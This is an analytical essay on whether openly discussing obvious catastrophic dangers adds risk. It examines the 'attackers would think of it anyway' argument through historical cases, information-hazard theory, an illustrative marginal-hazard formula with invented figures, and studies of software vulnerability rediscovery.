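# Openly discussing obvious catastrophic dangers: the argument that attackers would think of them anyway

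## What the argument claims and where it can be attacked

People who try to prevent catastrophes have to describe them. Biologists, security engineers, journalists and philosophers write about ways somebody might kill a great many people or disable something a whole country depends on. Much of this writing is open discussion, meaning that it describes a danger publicly but gives no technical instructions. Would-be attackers can read it too. The usual answer to that worry is that it does no harm, because any serious attacker would already have thought of the idea.

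People tend to assert this more than argue for it. The national security analyst Dallas Boyd (2011), in *Protecting Sensitive Information*, collected examples from American public life, most of them from the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The bluntest comes from Marvin Cetron, a forecaster who published lists of "unthinkable" terrorist plots: "I no longer worry about giving the bad guys ideas." Terrorists, Cetron went on, will think of any attack that he can. (He had once met the opposite view. By his own account, the State Department cut a prediction of his from a 1994 government report, for fear of giving terrorists an idea they might not have had.)

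In Slate's *A dangerous loophole in airport security* (2005), Andy Bowers described a gap in the way American airports enforced the No-Fly List. He said he had spotted it at first sight, so "any terrorist worth his AK-47 realized it a long time ago." Inferring what other people have noticed from what he noticed himself is risky. The phrase "worth his AK-47" also makes the claim impossible to refute, and therefore little reassurance to airline passengers, because Bowers could dismiss any terrorist who had missed the loophole as not worth his AK-47. The phrase "serious attacker" often has the same effect.

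Others in Boyd's collection rely on different evidence or none. The columnist Colbert King, who laid out an attack on a Washington landmark in 2000, assumed that it was on terrorists' lists. Bruce Alberts, then president of the US National Academy of Sciences, defended its journal for publishing a model of an attack on the food supply. He wrote that everything in it that a terrorist could use was a simple Google search away. Boyd calls this defence "familiar, yet spurious". Conceiving of the attack is part of every plot, and scattered facts that are harmless separately can be sensitive once someone gathers them. Boyd counters Cetron with a captured 1999 memo in which the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri admitted that he and his associates had noticed one class of weapons only because their enemies kept worrying about it aloud. This is only one memo, but Cetron's claim was universal, so one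 exception is enough to refute it.

Boyd acknowledges the evidence against his view. Since 2001 commentators had pointed out weaknesses in many targets without terrorists exploiting them, and no one had copied several simple, devastating attacks. He thinks one spectacular attack could overturn this record, so he would judge the danger in advance rather than from recent experience. That is defensible, but it means that years without such attacks could never count as evidence against his view.

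### Hobbs and the locks

The argument is a good deal older than the fear of terrorism. In 1851, the year of the Great Exhibition in London, the American locksmith A. C. Hobbs picked locks by Bramah and Chubb, two of the most respected English makers, and a quarrel broke out over whether anyone should discuss such things in print. In 1853 Hobbs and Dodd, in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks*, came down on the side of print. "Rogues are very keen in their profession", they wrote, and know far more about it than an author could teach them. (Later writers tend to credit the line to Hobbs alone. According to the preface, George Dodd put the materials together, Charles Tomlinson revised them and Hobbs corrected the sheets.)

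They compared this to the public exposure of how sellers adulterated London milk. Timid people objected that the exposure would teach the trick, but the milkmen already knew it, and only the buyers learned anything.

The argument works well for locks but badly for most of the dangers on Boyd's list. A professional burglar deals with locks for a living and a man who adulterates milk is in the milk trade, so both are specialists in the subject being discussed, but a person who wants to commit mass murder need not be a specialist in anything.

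Not everyone accepted the argument, even for locks. Price's *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys* includes a complaint that the lock-picking method had been in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* for nearly twenty years, noticed by very few people, until Hobbs "taught every lock-picker in England how to do it", or at least every one with the necessary tools and dexterity. If the complaint is fair, most of the people who might have misused the method still had not learned it after nearly two decades in print.

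Hobbs and Dodd also made a stronger argument. They said honest people need to know which locks are weak, because the dishonest will be the first to use the knowledge, and that open criticism spurs inventors to make better locks. In their view, the good from publication would outweigh any harm. This argument does not assume that rogues already know every weakness, but it does assume that buyers can get a different lock.

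Writers on computer security still reason this way. *Publish Your Threat Models!* (2025) urges software makers to publish their lists of what could go wrong with a product and what they have done about it, after removing anything unsuitable. It concedes that publication may expose a threat that nobody had anticipated or a defence that is too weak, but argues that an overlooked threat is a serious failing in any case and that publication is one way to find it.

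The claim that attackers already know has its modern users too, some with better evidence than Bowers had. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how people can influence the sources that AI search tools cite, justifies its own publication partly by pointing to a market. Firms already sell services of this kind, so a would-be manipulator can buy the know-how or watch others use it. Bowers had consulted only his own cleverness. (Even so, the researchers are holding back the templates they used to generate content.)

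### The longer case for openness

The people who have taken the argument furthest write about existential risk, meaning threats to the survival of humanity. They argue that repeating public knowledge adds no danger and that publishing a close variant of it adds very little. This reasoning extends easily to the idea of saturation, that so much dangerous biological information is already in print that one more item can hardly make things worse.

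If a layman reaches an idea in a day, specialists in the field have almost certainly had it already and probably think it trivial. Someone working from Wikipedia is not going to outdo a hostile state's secret service. Somebody else will also voice the idea soon, perhaps somebody less interested in prevention. Hushing an idea up can draw attention to it, and restricting discussion to a closed circle excludes others who could help.

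The argument does not extend to technical detail. The same writers would discuss general ideas about risk openly but keep dangerous specifications out of print. They reason that people planning prevention need the full list of dangers, while an attacker needs the technical means for only one, so a list of ideas is more useful to the planners.

Others draw a similar line, though not always in the same place. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, records that some participants favoured sharing high-level findings widely and reserving detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. Under that approach, an elaborate scenario could be unsuitable for public release even if it contained no instructions.

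The weakest of these considerations is probably that somebody else will say the same thing soon. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) study the publication of AI research and ask whether an attacker would have obtained the knowledge anyway, which they call counterfactual possession. For ideas, a better name is counterfactual availability, meaning the degree to which attackers would get the idea even if this speaker stayed silent. Attackers might work it out themselves, hear it from one another, or read it in somebody else's publication. Shevlane and Dafoe would leave that last possibility out of the decision. They argue that each researcher should ask what choice they would want the whole field to make, because otherwise everyone could justify publishing by expecting someone else to do it.

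### Four premises

Taken apart, the argument rests on four premises:

1. Serious attackers would find the idea without help.
2. Those are the attackers who matter.
3. Open discussion gives attackers nothing beyond the idea itself.
4. Open discussion helps defenders.

If premises 1 to 3 all hold, the marginal hazard (the danger that one act of disclosure adds to what would have existed without it) is about zero. Premise 4 then supplies a reason to speak. The argument is attractive because even a slight benefit is then enough to justify disclosure, with no hazard to weigh against it. If any of the first three premises fails, disclosure adds some hazard. The benefit may still be larger, but the two have to be compared.

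The standard replies dispute different premises, and people who mix them up can easily talk past an opponent. Someone who says that ideas look obvious only in hindsight is denying that attackers would find the idea. Bowers judged how hard the loophole was to spot after he had spotted it, so hindsight bias (the tendency to judge something more predictable once you know it) could have misled him.

A critic who says that many attackers are unimaginative can accept that a hostile state or a well-run terrorist organisation has thought of everything, but dispute that these are the only attackers worth worrying about. There may also be people who are able to carry out an attack but unlikely to think of it themselves, and publishing the idea could lead them to attempt one they otherwise wouldn't.

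The reply about credible speakers applies even if every attacker has already had the idea. Attackers have many other ideas too, and when an expert or a government minister warns about this one, they learn that a knowledgeable person thinks it is real, feasible or serious. A speaker can give them that endorsement without introducing a new idea, which premise 3 rules out.

The remaining question is whether open discussion helps defenders. An idea obvious enough to occur to every attacker has probably occurred to the defenders as well, which weakens the argument. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that where a technology has a single, obvious misuse, sounding the alarm is redundant. An advocate of openness therefore needs to show either that defenders know less than attackers, as in the milk example, where sellers knew and buyers did not, or that defenders know but do nothing, in which case publicity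 can shame them into acting. The law professor Laura Donohue, another of the commentators in Boyd, makes roughly the second case when she argues that censorship would reduce the pressure on the state and private industry.

Pressure to fix a weakness does little good, though, if nobody can fix it. In *Random Developer's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, Random Developer (2025) points out that computer security's rule of warning the maker before the public depends on flaws that somebody can fix. Some weaknesses in the physical world have no fix, or only a ruinously expensive one, and specialists may already know about them. Random Developer bluntly advises keeping quiet about these.

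One can also defend openness without claiming that attackers would have had the idea. In December 2024 the *Technical report on mirror bacteria feasibility and risks* described a danger from hypothetical bacteria made of mirror images of the molecules in natural ones. The case for releasing it was that reckless or malicious people would struggle to make such organisms on their own, so disclosure gave them very little to act on in the near term. Disclosure also warned well-meaning scientists and funders who might otherwise have unwittingly helped them. This kind of defence depends on how hard the idea is to carry out, and it hardly matters whether the idea was obvious.

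### Idea hazards and attention hazards

The usual vocabulary for these harms comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Information Hazards* (2011), he defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information, or from the possibility that it will spread, when the information may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sorts these hazards by what people share. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea alone, without a detailed specification. One of his examples is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. An attention hazard comes from merely drawing attention to an especially potent idea or piece of data, even one that is already "known".

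Advocates of open discussion want to withhold data, such as detailed instructions, and let ideas circulate. This is safe only where idea hazards, the dangers of the ideas alone, are small. An idea is of little use to an attacker if the details are hard to work out, but if a trained person could work them out within a week, most of the danger lies in the idea and withholding the instructions gives little protection.

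Bostrom says it is a mistake to assume that repeating public knowledge does no harm. An adversary has countless ways of doing harm to search through, and discussing some of them makes them stand out. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. The lock-picking method in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* was an example, if Price's complaint is accurate. Bostrom agrees with advocates of openness that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire. His example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. He sets aside how common or serious any of these harms are. His typology lists ways the premises could fail, and it takes evidence to show whether they do in a given case.

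Almost every step of the longer case for openness has drawn a reply. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, agree that people can share easily discovered hazards widely if the only likely attackers are few and highly sophisticated. They disagree where the attackers are many and unsophisticated, since many of them would never have the idea on their own. They also see no clear boundary around the dangerous material, because the most hazardous piece of information is the one that is hardest to find, and it need not be an experimental result. They would answer anyone fairly sure that the world is saturated by saying that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it. The remaining replies don't depend on biology. Outsiders do sometimes have new and important ideas, so the layman's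 one day of thought proves little. The prospect that someone more reckless will disclose the hazard justifies going first only if that disclosure is imminent, and otherwise the delay is worth having. Targeted disclosure, which means telling only the people who can reduce the danger, often brings most of the benefit for much less of the risk. Starting that way also leaves the option of publishing later, which is useful because publication can't be undone.

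Lewis and colleagues do not argue for secrecy as a rule, and one of their cases shows its drawbacks. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin and said that existing antitoxins could not neutralise it. They withheld its genetic sequence for safety, which also restricted who could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received the strain, they found that an existing antitoxin worked.

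## How to estimate the danger that discussion adds

To judge how much danger open discussion adds, a speaker first has to estimate the risk if they keep quiet, and then how much higher it would be if they described the danger. Researchers who estimate the risks of AI systems work in this order. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first quantifies each scenario as it would run without language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert review, and then estimates what the models add.

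If each speaker's baseline is what earlier speakers have already made public, each addition can look small while the total danger grows. Suppose ten articles each bring an idea to a different, random 3% of the people who could misuse it. Each writer can truthfully say that their article made little difference, but together they have reached about a quarter of those people.

### A calculation from computer security

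Eric Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), worked out when a researcher should report a software flaw. If the researcher is the first person to find the flaw and reports it, the maker releases a fix, but attackers learn of the flaw at the same time and break into machines whose owners are slow to install the fix. C_pub is the damage from those break-ins.

If the researcher says nothing, perhaps nobody malicious ever finds the flaw, and then it costs nothing. But with some probability p_r an attacker does find it and exploits it quietly for a while, at a cost of C_priv, until somebody notices and the flaw becomes public anyway. Then the world pays C_pub as well. So reporting lowers the expected cost only if

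p_r × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If the quiet break-ins did as much damage as the public ones, the chance of rediscovery would have to be above 50% for disclosure to be worthwhile. If they did a quarter as much, it would have to be above 80%. These thresholds are high even though Rescorla favoured disclosure by assuming that everyone who rediscovers a flaw is malicious.

People who say that attackers "would have thought of it anyway" are claiming that p_r, the probability of rediscovery, is close to 1. Rescorla's calculation shows that probable rediscovery isn't enough to justify disclosure, because silence leaves some chance that the harm never happens and some chance that it happens later, and he counts either as better than causing it immediately.

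The weak point is p_r. Rescorla assumed that people find flaws in random order, so knowing what one person found does little to predict what the next will find. He conceded that if everyone found flaws in the same order, someone else would soon find a flaw that a researcher had kept quiet about. When Rescorla defended the paper on a mailing list that June, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that, in his long experience, the bugs he found were ones that others were likely to find. Rescorla replied that this was an open question that nobody had studied enough. People have since tried to measure it. The objection is stronger for obvious ideas than for obscure bugs, because an obvious idea is more or less by definition one that many people think of.

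### Building the formula

Rescorla could use a single p_r because a software flaw that one attacker exploits tends to get out to the rest. An idea for a catastrophe need not spread like that. What matters is how many separate people have it and what they are able to do with it, so the calculation has to sort attackers into types. For each type it needs five quantities:

- N, the number of people or groups of that type
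- λ, the yearly rate at which one of them hits on the idea without this speaker's help
- T, the number of years the estimate covers
- k, the chance that one of them, once they have the idea, can and will act on it
- r, the chance that the discussion reaches one of them

If a given type of attacker finds the idea at a steady rate of λ per year, the probability that they still haven't found it after T years is e^(−λT). When λ is small, it is close to the chance of finding the idea in any one year, but a rate of 0.5 means a yearly chance of 39%. The probability that they have found it within T years, 1 − e^(−λT), is the idea's counterfactual availability to that type. This excludes the possibility that another writer will publish the idea, which Shevlane and Dafoe advise against counting.

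Discussion creates a new attempt only when three things are true of the same person. They would not have found the idea alone, the discussion reaches them, and they act on it. Multiplying the chances and adding up the types gives

added attempts = Σ N · k · r · e^(−λT)

Here is an example covering ten years. All its figures are invented, and they describe no real danger.

| Type of attacker | N | λ | k | r | Attempts without discussion | Attempts that discussion adds |
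|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few planners | 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| Capable but uninventive | 100 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.181 | 0.246 |
| Many unskilled | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| All | | | | | 1.18 | 0.26 |

Capable but uninventive attackers account for about 94% of the whole increase. If all 100 of them had the idea, one on average would act on it. Without discussion, 18% would find the idea within ten years and 82% would not. Discussion reaches 30% of them, so it adds 1 × 0.82 × 0.3 = 0.246 expected attempts.

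The planners account for 84% of the attempts that would happen if everyone kept quiet, but for less than 3% of the attempts that discussion adds. Estimating the added danger means asking who would become more likely to make an attempt after the discussion. Someone who asks instead who is most likely to make one will correctly answer "the planners", notice that the planners already know, and wrongly conclude that discussion is safe.

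The question of who is most likely to attack is easy to confuse with the question of whom an article will affect, because the research on the first, more familiar question is sound. *Who Should We Fear More* (2020) models a biological attack as a chain of steps an attacker must complete. Attackers vary enormously in power, and weak ones far outnumber powerful ones. If an attack happens, a powerful attacker is still the likely culprit in the model, because weak ones fail somewhere along a long chain. With fewer steps, weaker attackers quickly become the more likely culprits. This result can help a government decide whom to watch, but it doesn't show whom an article will affect, since a powerful attacker may already have had the idea.

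In the example, discussion raises the expected number of attempts from about 1.18 to 1.44. Since 1.18 is 82% of 1.44, discussion reduces the total expected damage only if it helps defenders cut the damage from the average attempt by more than about 18%. Whether they can do that varies a lot from one danger to another.

Percentages like these can mislead on their own. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating an increase in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The example works out to a 22% increase in expected attempts, which may be trivial for one danger and intolerable for another.

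### Which assumptions carry the result

Since the numbers are invented, the total is worth little. It is more useful to see what happens to it when the assumptions change.

| Change to the example | Attempts added | Cut in damage needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 18% |
| Capable but uninventive: λ = 0.1 instead of 0.02 | 0.13 | 7% |
| Capable but uninventive: λ = 0.5, as for the planners | 0.02 | 1% |
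| Capable but uninventive: r = 0.03 instead of 0.3 | 0.04 | 3% |
| Capable but uninventive: r = 1 | 0.84 | 42% |
| Planners: λ = 0.1 instead of 0.5 | 0.62 | 43% |

The number of new attempts is proportional to the number of people who hear the idea and could carry it out but would not have thought of it themselves. This audience is the factor a speaker controls most directly, for instance by choosing between a specialist seminar and a newspaper.

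Changes in inventiveness affect the estimate less evenly because λ is in an exponent. Cutting λ for the capable but uninventive from 0.02 to 0.002 barely matters, since most of them wouldn't have found the idea within ten years anyway. Raising it to 0.5 almost eliminates the hazard. An advocate of openness therefore needs evidence about how often fairly ordinary capable people come up with such ideas, because stories about the ingenuity of the best attackers don't change the main term.

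The last line of the table is also a problem for the advocate. With λ at 0.1, a planner still has a 63% chance of finding the idea within ten years, which many people would describe as "they would probably have thought of it". Yet at that rate the planners become the largest source of added attempts. They add fewer attempts than the capable but uninventive only if each planner has more than about a 75% chance of finding the idea alone.

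An average can also hide differences between planners. Suppose that four of the five planners are very inventive and the fifth would never have had the idea. Discussion then adds 0.2 attempts through that one planner, nearly as many as through all 100 of the capable but uninventive. So even if serious attackers in general would think of the idea themselves, discussion could still add danger by giving it to the one who wouldn't.

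### The Goldilocks zone

Shevlane and Dafoe argue, without using numbers, that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, who are good enough to apply the knowledge but not good enough to discover it. The formula gives the same pattern. Greater capability tends to raise both k and λ. k is close to zero for the least capable people and e^(−λT) is close to zero for the most capable, so their product is largest somewhere in between.

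The zone's edges depend on how hard the knowledge is to discover and to use. Shevlane and Dafoe describe an "Einstein case", in which only a handful of the world's best scientists could have produced the knowledge. Independent discovery can then be ignored, so the zone extends up to include the most capable attackers. If every λ in the example were zero, the planners would add one full attempt and the capable but uninventive only 0.3. At the other extreme is the "script kiddie" case, named after the slang for people who run attack tools that others wrote. In this case the knowledge takes almost no skill to use, so the zone extends down to the unskilled. If k for the 10,000 unskilled rose from 0.00001 to 0.001, they would add 0.99 attempts, four times as many as the capable but uninventive.

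An obvious idea is about as far from the Einstein case as possible. This supports the argument for openness where the best attackers are concerned, but it has no bearing on the lower edge, which depends on how hard the idea is to carry out.

The formula covers most of the attacker-side factors that Shevlane and Dafoe list. Independent discovery is λ, and sharing among attackers raises λ because one inventive attacker can supply the rest. Receptiveness, meaning whether attackers will read and understand the material, belongs mostly to r and depends partly on the channel and the presentation. Sufficiency, meaning how much of what an attack requires is in the publication, belongs to k. The formula has no variable for transferability, meaning how easily an attacker can use defensive knowledge for offense. For example, a description of how defenders detect something may show an attacker how to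 avoid detection, which would make attempts more damaging but not more common.

They also expect different parts of a publication to help different people. A strong scientific insight most helps highly capable actors who could not quite have reached it themselves, while ready-made code most helps weaker ones, since a strong actor could rebuild the code from the paper. Open discussion conveys ideas without instructions, so if the pattern carries over, it should mainly help people towards the top of the zone, who can fill in the details themselves.

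The same authors warn against judging by the most capable attackers alone. Their example is AI that writes text, which states might use for propaganda. A state may well employ researchers who could build such a system unaided, but many others with less talent and computing power could not. They add that a range of actors might be able to rebuild a system from a published paper, while very few outside the research community could have come up with the original idea. An attacker's ability to follow an idea is therefore poor evidence that they could have originated it, and people who estimate λ by asking whether attackers are competent are probably measuring k instead.

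The formula also quantifies the contrast Lewis and colleagues draw between a few sophisticated attackers and many unsophisticated ones. If we expect only the few sophisticated attackers, only the first row of the example applies, and discussing an easily found idea adds 0.007 attempts.

Lewis and colleagues' worry about the crowd applies only if its members are unlikely to think of the idea themselves but able to carry it out. The 10,000 unskilled attackers in the example hardly ever find the idea alone, but telling a tenth of them adds only 0.010 attempts, because almost none of them can act on it. Lewis and colleagues allow for this when they distinguish the ability to generate a hazard from the ability to misuse it. They point out that one person could exploit a flaw in a banking program, whereas even perfect knowledge of nuclear weapons is useful only to something like a large state.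 The size of the crowd therefore hardly matters for dangers of the nuclear kind.

### When the idea only arrives sooner

The formula counts an attempt as added only if it would not otherwise have happened within the ten years. Someone who hears the idea in year one but would have found it in year six anyway adds nothing to the sum. But the attack may come five years sooner, so its victims lose those years and defenders have less time to prepare.

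Most of this added danger comes from the group that the formula treats as harmless. In the example, a planner who finds the idea alone takes 1.9 years on average. Suppose defences are improving anyway, so the damage from an attempt falls by 10% a year, and planners act as soon as they have the idea. Telling all five of them today then does as much harm as about 0.17 extra attempts at today's level of damage. That is about 25 times the 0.007 in the table, and more than two thirds of the contribution from the capable but uninventive.

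Even if every attacker would have thought of an idea anyway, discussing it can still add danger by giving it to them earlier, unless they would have thought of it soon. The added danger disappears if something other than the idea is delaying them. A group that is waiting three years for money or materials gains nothing from having the idea two years early.

### What the sum leaves out

This arithmetic counts every attempt equally, but planners may do far more damage per attempt than capable but uninventive attackers. The ranking is fairly robust to this, since planners' attempts would have to be about 36 times as damaging to match the others' share of the added harm, but the break-even point is not. If a planner's attempt does ten times the damage, discussion needs to cut total damage by only about 3% to break even, because so much of the harm would have happened anyway and a small improvement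 in defence reduces all of it. This is probably the best quantitative argument for openness, and it relies on defences that work against the strongest attackers.

The sum also assumes that discussion can change only whether a person has the idea. But a warning from a credible source could raise k among people who had the idea long ago and never took it seriously. If it raised the planners' k from 0.2 to 0.25, it would add about 0.25 attempts, as many as the capable but uninventive contribute in the original example. The formula can also give too high a net addition, if some of the people who take up the new idea would otherwise have attacked in another way.

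The value of k also changes over ten years. Lewis and colleagues advise judging a hazard by where the technology is heading, since information can become more dangerous when a technique it depends on gets cheaper. A published idea that nobody can use today will still be available to people who can use it later.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, shows how large such a shift might be. Righetti estimates the yearly chance that an individual or a group of up to five deliberately causes an epidemic, using much the same structure as the example above. The estimate covers three types of people: about 150,000 with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million science and engineering graduates, and 200 million others. For each type, Righetti estimates how many could do the work, how many would get past the authorities and how many would try in a given year,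 which amounts to splitting k into three. The baseline is about 89,000 people with the ability and a 0.15% chance of an epidemic per year. If AI systems could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning, these figures would rise to 981,000 people and about 1%, before any safeguards.

Other modellers sort attackers more finely. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses capability tiers that run up to OC5 and ties each scenario to one tier, one kind of target and one method. Finer sorting helps with cases like the planner who would never have had the idea, but every extra type needs its own estimates of N, λ, k and r.

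Righetti acknowledges that such inputs are very uncertain. The 90% range around the 0.15% estimate runs from 0.02% to 1.4%, a seventyfold spread. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work and put the chance at 0.1%, with a range from 0.01% to 1%. Because they had seen Righetti's analysis, their agreement is weaker evidence than eleven independent estimates would be. Much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how many highly trained people would ever want to do such a thing. Righetti notes that experts with similar models of nuclear terrorism have reached vastly different conclusions, and these events are so rare that the record does little to show who was right.

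Some of this uncertainty matters less for deciding whether to speak than for forecasting attempts. If an estimate of k is wrong by the same factor for every type, expected attempts with and without discussion are both wrong by that factor, so the 18% does not change. Errors in λ or r do not cancel in this way. A speaker with only a week to study the question should therefore spend it on how readily capable people find such ideas and who is likely to be listening, rather than on the total number of would-be mass murderers.

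## How often others reach the same idea on their own

The first premise, that serious attackers would find the idea without help, depends on how often people reach the same idea independently. Scholars have collected examples of this from the history of science for a century, and computer security researchers have measured how often different people find the same software flaw.

### Coincidences in science

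*Are Inventions Inevitable?*, a 1922 paper by William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Ogburn and Thomas thought that once a culture has the parts of an invention, somebody will put them together.

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that multiple discovery is the normal case and that a discovery with only one finder is the exception that needs explaining. He thought that other people had often been working toward the same discovery and gave up when they saw it in print. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two finders, 51 had three and 34 had four or more.

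These lists show that even very original ideas can occur to several people at about the same time, but not how often that happens. Calculating a rate would also require counting the discoveries that only one person made, which the lists leave out. Merton's explanation makes the counting harder, because under it any discovery with one finder could be one that others would soon have made. The lists also favour famous discoveries in busy fields, and their compilers had to decide how alike two discoveries must be to count as the same.

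Estimating a rate from Merton's list requires an assumption about how people search. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching at random for an apple on a tree with 1,000 apples. About 184 apples would have two hands on them, 61 would have three and 15 would have four. These figures are close to Merton's counts of 179 discoveries with two finders, 51 with three and 17 with four. In Price's model, 42% of the apples that anybody reaches have more than one hand on them. But Merton's list also has eleven discoveries with six or more finders, and the model predicts fewer than one. Some discoveries were evidently much easier to reach than others, so the list is compatible with far more discoveries that only one person would have made than the model predicts.

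### Software flaws

Software makers record the flaws that people report to them, including those that only one person reported. This gives researchers a total to divide by, which historians lack, and lets them estimate a rediscovery rate, the share of findings that someone else makes independently in a given period.

*The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) tests Rescorla's assumption that people rarely rediscover the same security flaw. Ozment went through three years of Microsoft's security bulletins, which sometimes credit more than one person for a flaw. Where they did, he used the finders' announcements or emails to check that they had worked separately. Twelve flaws had two independent finders, and two flaws had three. He thinks this is an undercount, because Microsoft usually released a fix within three months, after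 which nobody had a reason to report the flaw again.

Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, had rare access to the records of a private group that finds software flaws and writes code to exploit them. They call the group BUSBY and treat its collection as a rough substitute for a state's secret stock of exploits. They wanted to know how many of the flaws in the collection outsiders later found and made public.

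The largest of the three studies, *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), counted duplicate reports of mostly serious flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

| Study | Flaws | What counts as rediscovery | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment | 182 in Microsoft products, 2002–2004 | Another independent report before the fix | 7.7% |
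| Ablon and Bogart | 207 held by one private group, 2002–2016 | An outsider finds the flaw and it becomes public | 0.87% in 90 days, 5.76% in a year, about 40% over 14 years |
| Herr and colleagues | 2,679 in four products, 2009–2017 | A report from a second party, usually before the fix | 12.7% overall (OpenSSL 3.5%, Chrome 10.8%, Firefox 14.0%, Android 21.9%) |

The rates differ partly because the studies compare different people. Herr and colleagues count any two parties who report the same flaw. Ablon and Bogart compare one expert group with the public, and suggest private groups look for different flaws with different techniques.

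Record-keeping can make the measured rate of rediscovery too low or too high. In 2014 two teams found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for years, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them. The first version of Herr and colleagues' paper counted some duplicates that Google's testing software had generated automatically, and removing these and other errors lowered the Chrome and Firefox rates by about three percentage points. The rate also varies with the severity of the flaw. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward schemes for finding flaws, told Herr and colleagues that people rediscovered 16.9% of its most severe flaws and 28.1% of those in the next tier down.

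The gap between the two 2017 studies is probably smaller than their headline figures suggest. Ablon and Bogart's 5.76% is a median over one-year periods that varied widely. In a separate analysis of 127 of the flaws, they estimated that a flaw stays secret for 6.9 years on average. If the risk of discovery is constant, as they assumed there, an average of 6.9 years implies a yearly rate of about 13.5%, more than double the headline. (The separate analysis left out flaws whose fate was unclear and those that had disappeared when programmers rewrote the code, which probably explains part of the difference.)

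The security writer Hanno Böck objects that nobody could work out the true rate from BUSBY's records without knowing every secret flaw that every other group holds. Attackers who find a flaw and keep quiet about it don't appear in the data, so the real rate must be higher than the measured one, by an unknown amount. In slides presenting the research, Ablon accepts that comparing several private collections would have been better.

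Ozment was right that his examples disproved the idea that rediscovery is rare enough to ignore. But none of these rates reaches the 50% that Rescorla's calculation requires when quiet and public break-ins do equal damage. The highest was about 40%, for BUSBY's flaws, and only over 14 years.

### Why obvious things are different

An average rediscovery rate can understate how often people find the most obvious flaws. Among the Chrome flaws that had at least one duplicate report, about 20% had more than one, and for Firefox and Android the share was around 30%. One flaw had eleven duplicates. If every Chrome flaw were equally easy to find, and people searched independently, only about 6% of the duplicated ones would have had a second duplicate. So either a minority of flaws are much easier to find than the rest, or people were not searching independently.

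If some flaws are easier to find than others, that supports Thor Lancelot Simon's objection to Rescorla. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of Chromium and Firefox, uses the probability of rediscovery to measure how difficult a flaw is to find. An obvious idea for an attack would have a rediscovery rate far above 13%, but it is hard to know that an idea is obvious without already having seen it.

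The other explanation, that hunters influence one another, gives less support to the argument for openness. Herr and colleagues give the example of two well-known researchers who had been publishing flaws in one of Microsoft's security programs. Anyone following their work would have concluded that the program was a good place to look for more. Ozment likewise expected a new kind of flaw or target to set off a wave of similar discoveries, and he counted 22 flaws that appeared in graphics software within three months in 2004. People who find a flaw during such a wave may never have seen the other finders' reports, but they might not have looked there if nobody had published anything, so their rediscovery is poor evidence that they would have found the flaw if everyone had stayed silent.

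These rates also describe groups of people. If 100 equally good hunters together have a 12.7% chance of finding a particular flaw within a year, each has a chance of only about 0.14%. In the calculation of added danger, λ is the rate for one attacker, so using 12.7% there would greatly exaggerate that rate unless attackers share what they find.

Software flaws also differ from ideas in who looks for them and how specific they are. Flaw hunters know what they are looking for and are often paid to find it, while many capable but uninventive attackers may not be looking at all. But two people rediscover a flaw only if they find the same fault in the same program, whereas a broad idea, such as attacking a food supply, is much easier to reach because many trains of thought lead to it. The software rates could therefore be too high or too low for ideas, probably depending on how general the idea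 is.

### When everyone has the same tools

All three studies predate AI systems that can find flaws by themselves, so their rates are out of date. The clearest evidence of change comes from the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle the security reports they receive, described the change in a comment reproduced by Simon Willison (2026). About two years earlier, they had been getting two or three reports a week. Over the next year the number rose to about ten a week, but the whole increase was "AI slop", meaning worthless machine-written reports. Since the start of 2026 they have been getting five to ten a day, most of them correct. Every day, they also see different people report the same bug, found with the same or slightly different tools. Tarreau says this had never happened before.

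If "every day" means at least one duplicate among five to ten reports, at least a tenth of the reports are duplicates. That is a rough inference from a passing remark, and a share of reports isn't quite the same as a share of flaws. The speed of rediscovery is more striking. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, wrote that different groups were reporting the same kernel flaw within the few days it takes to get a fix accepted. In Herr and colleagues' data, the rediscovery rate for Chrome flaws took three months to reach 9.5%.

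The likely reason is that people who ask similar models similar questions get similar answers. Ozment's first reason for rediscovery was that people use similar tools, and AI has made the same few tools available to everyone. Rescorla's assumption that people find flaws in random order is weakest when they share tools in this way.

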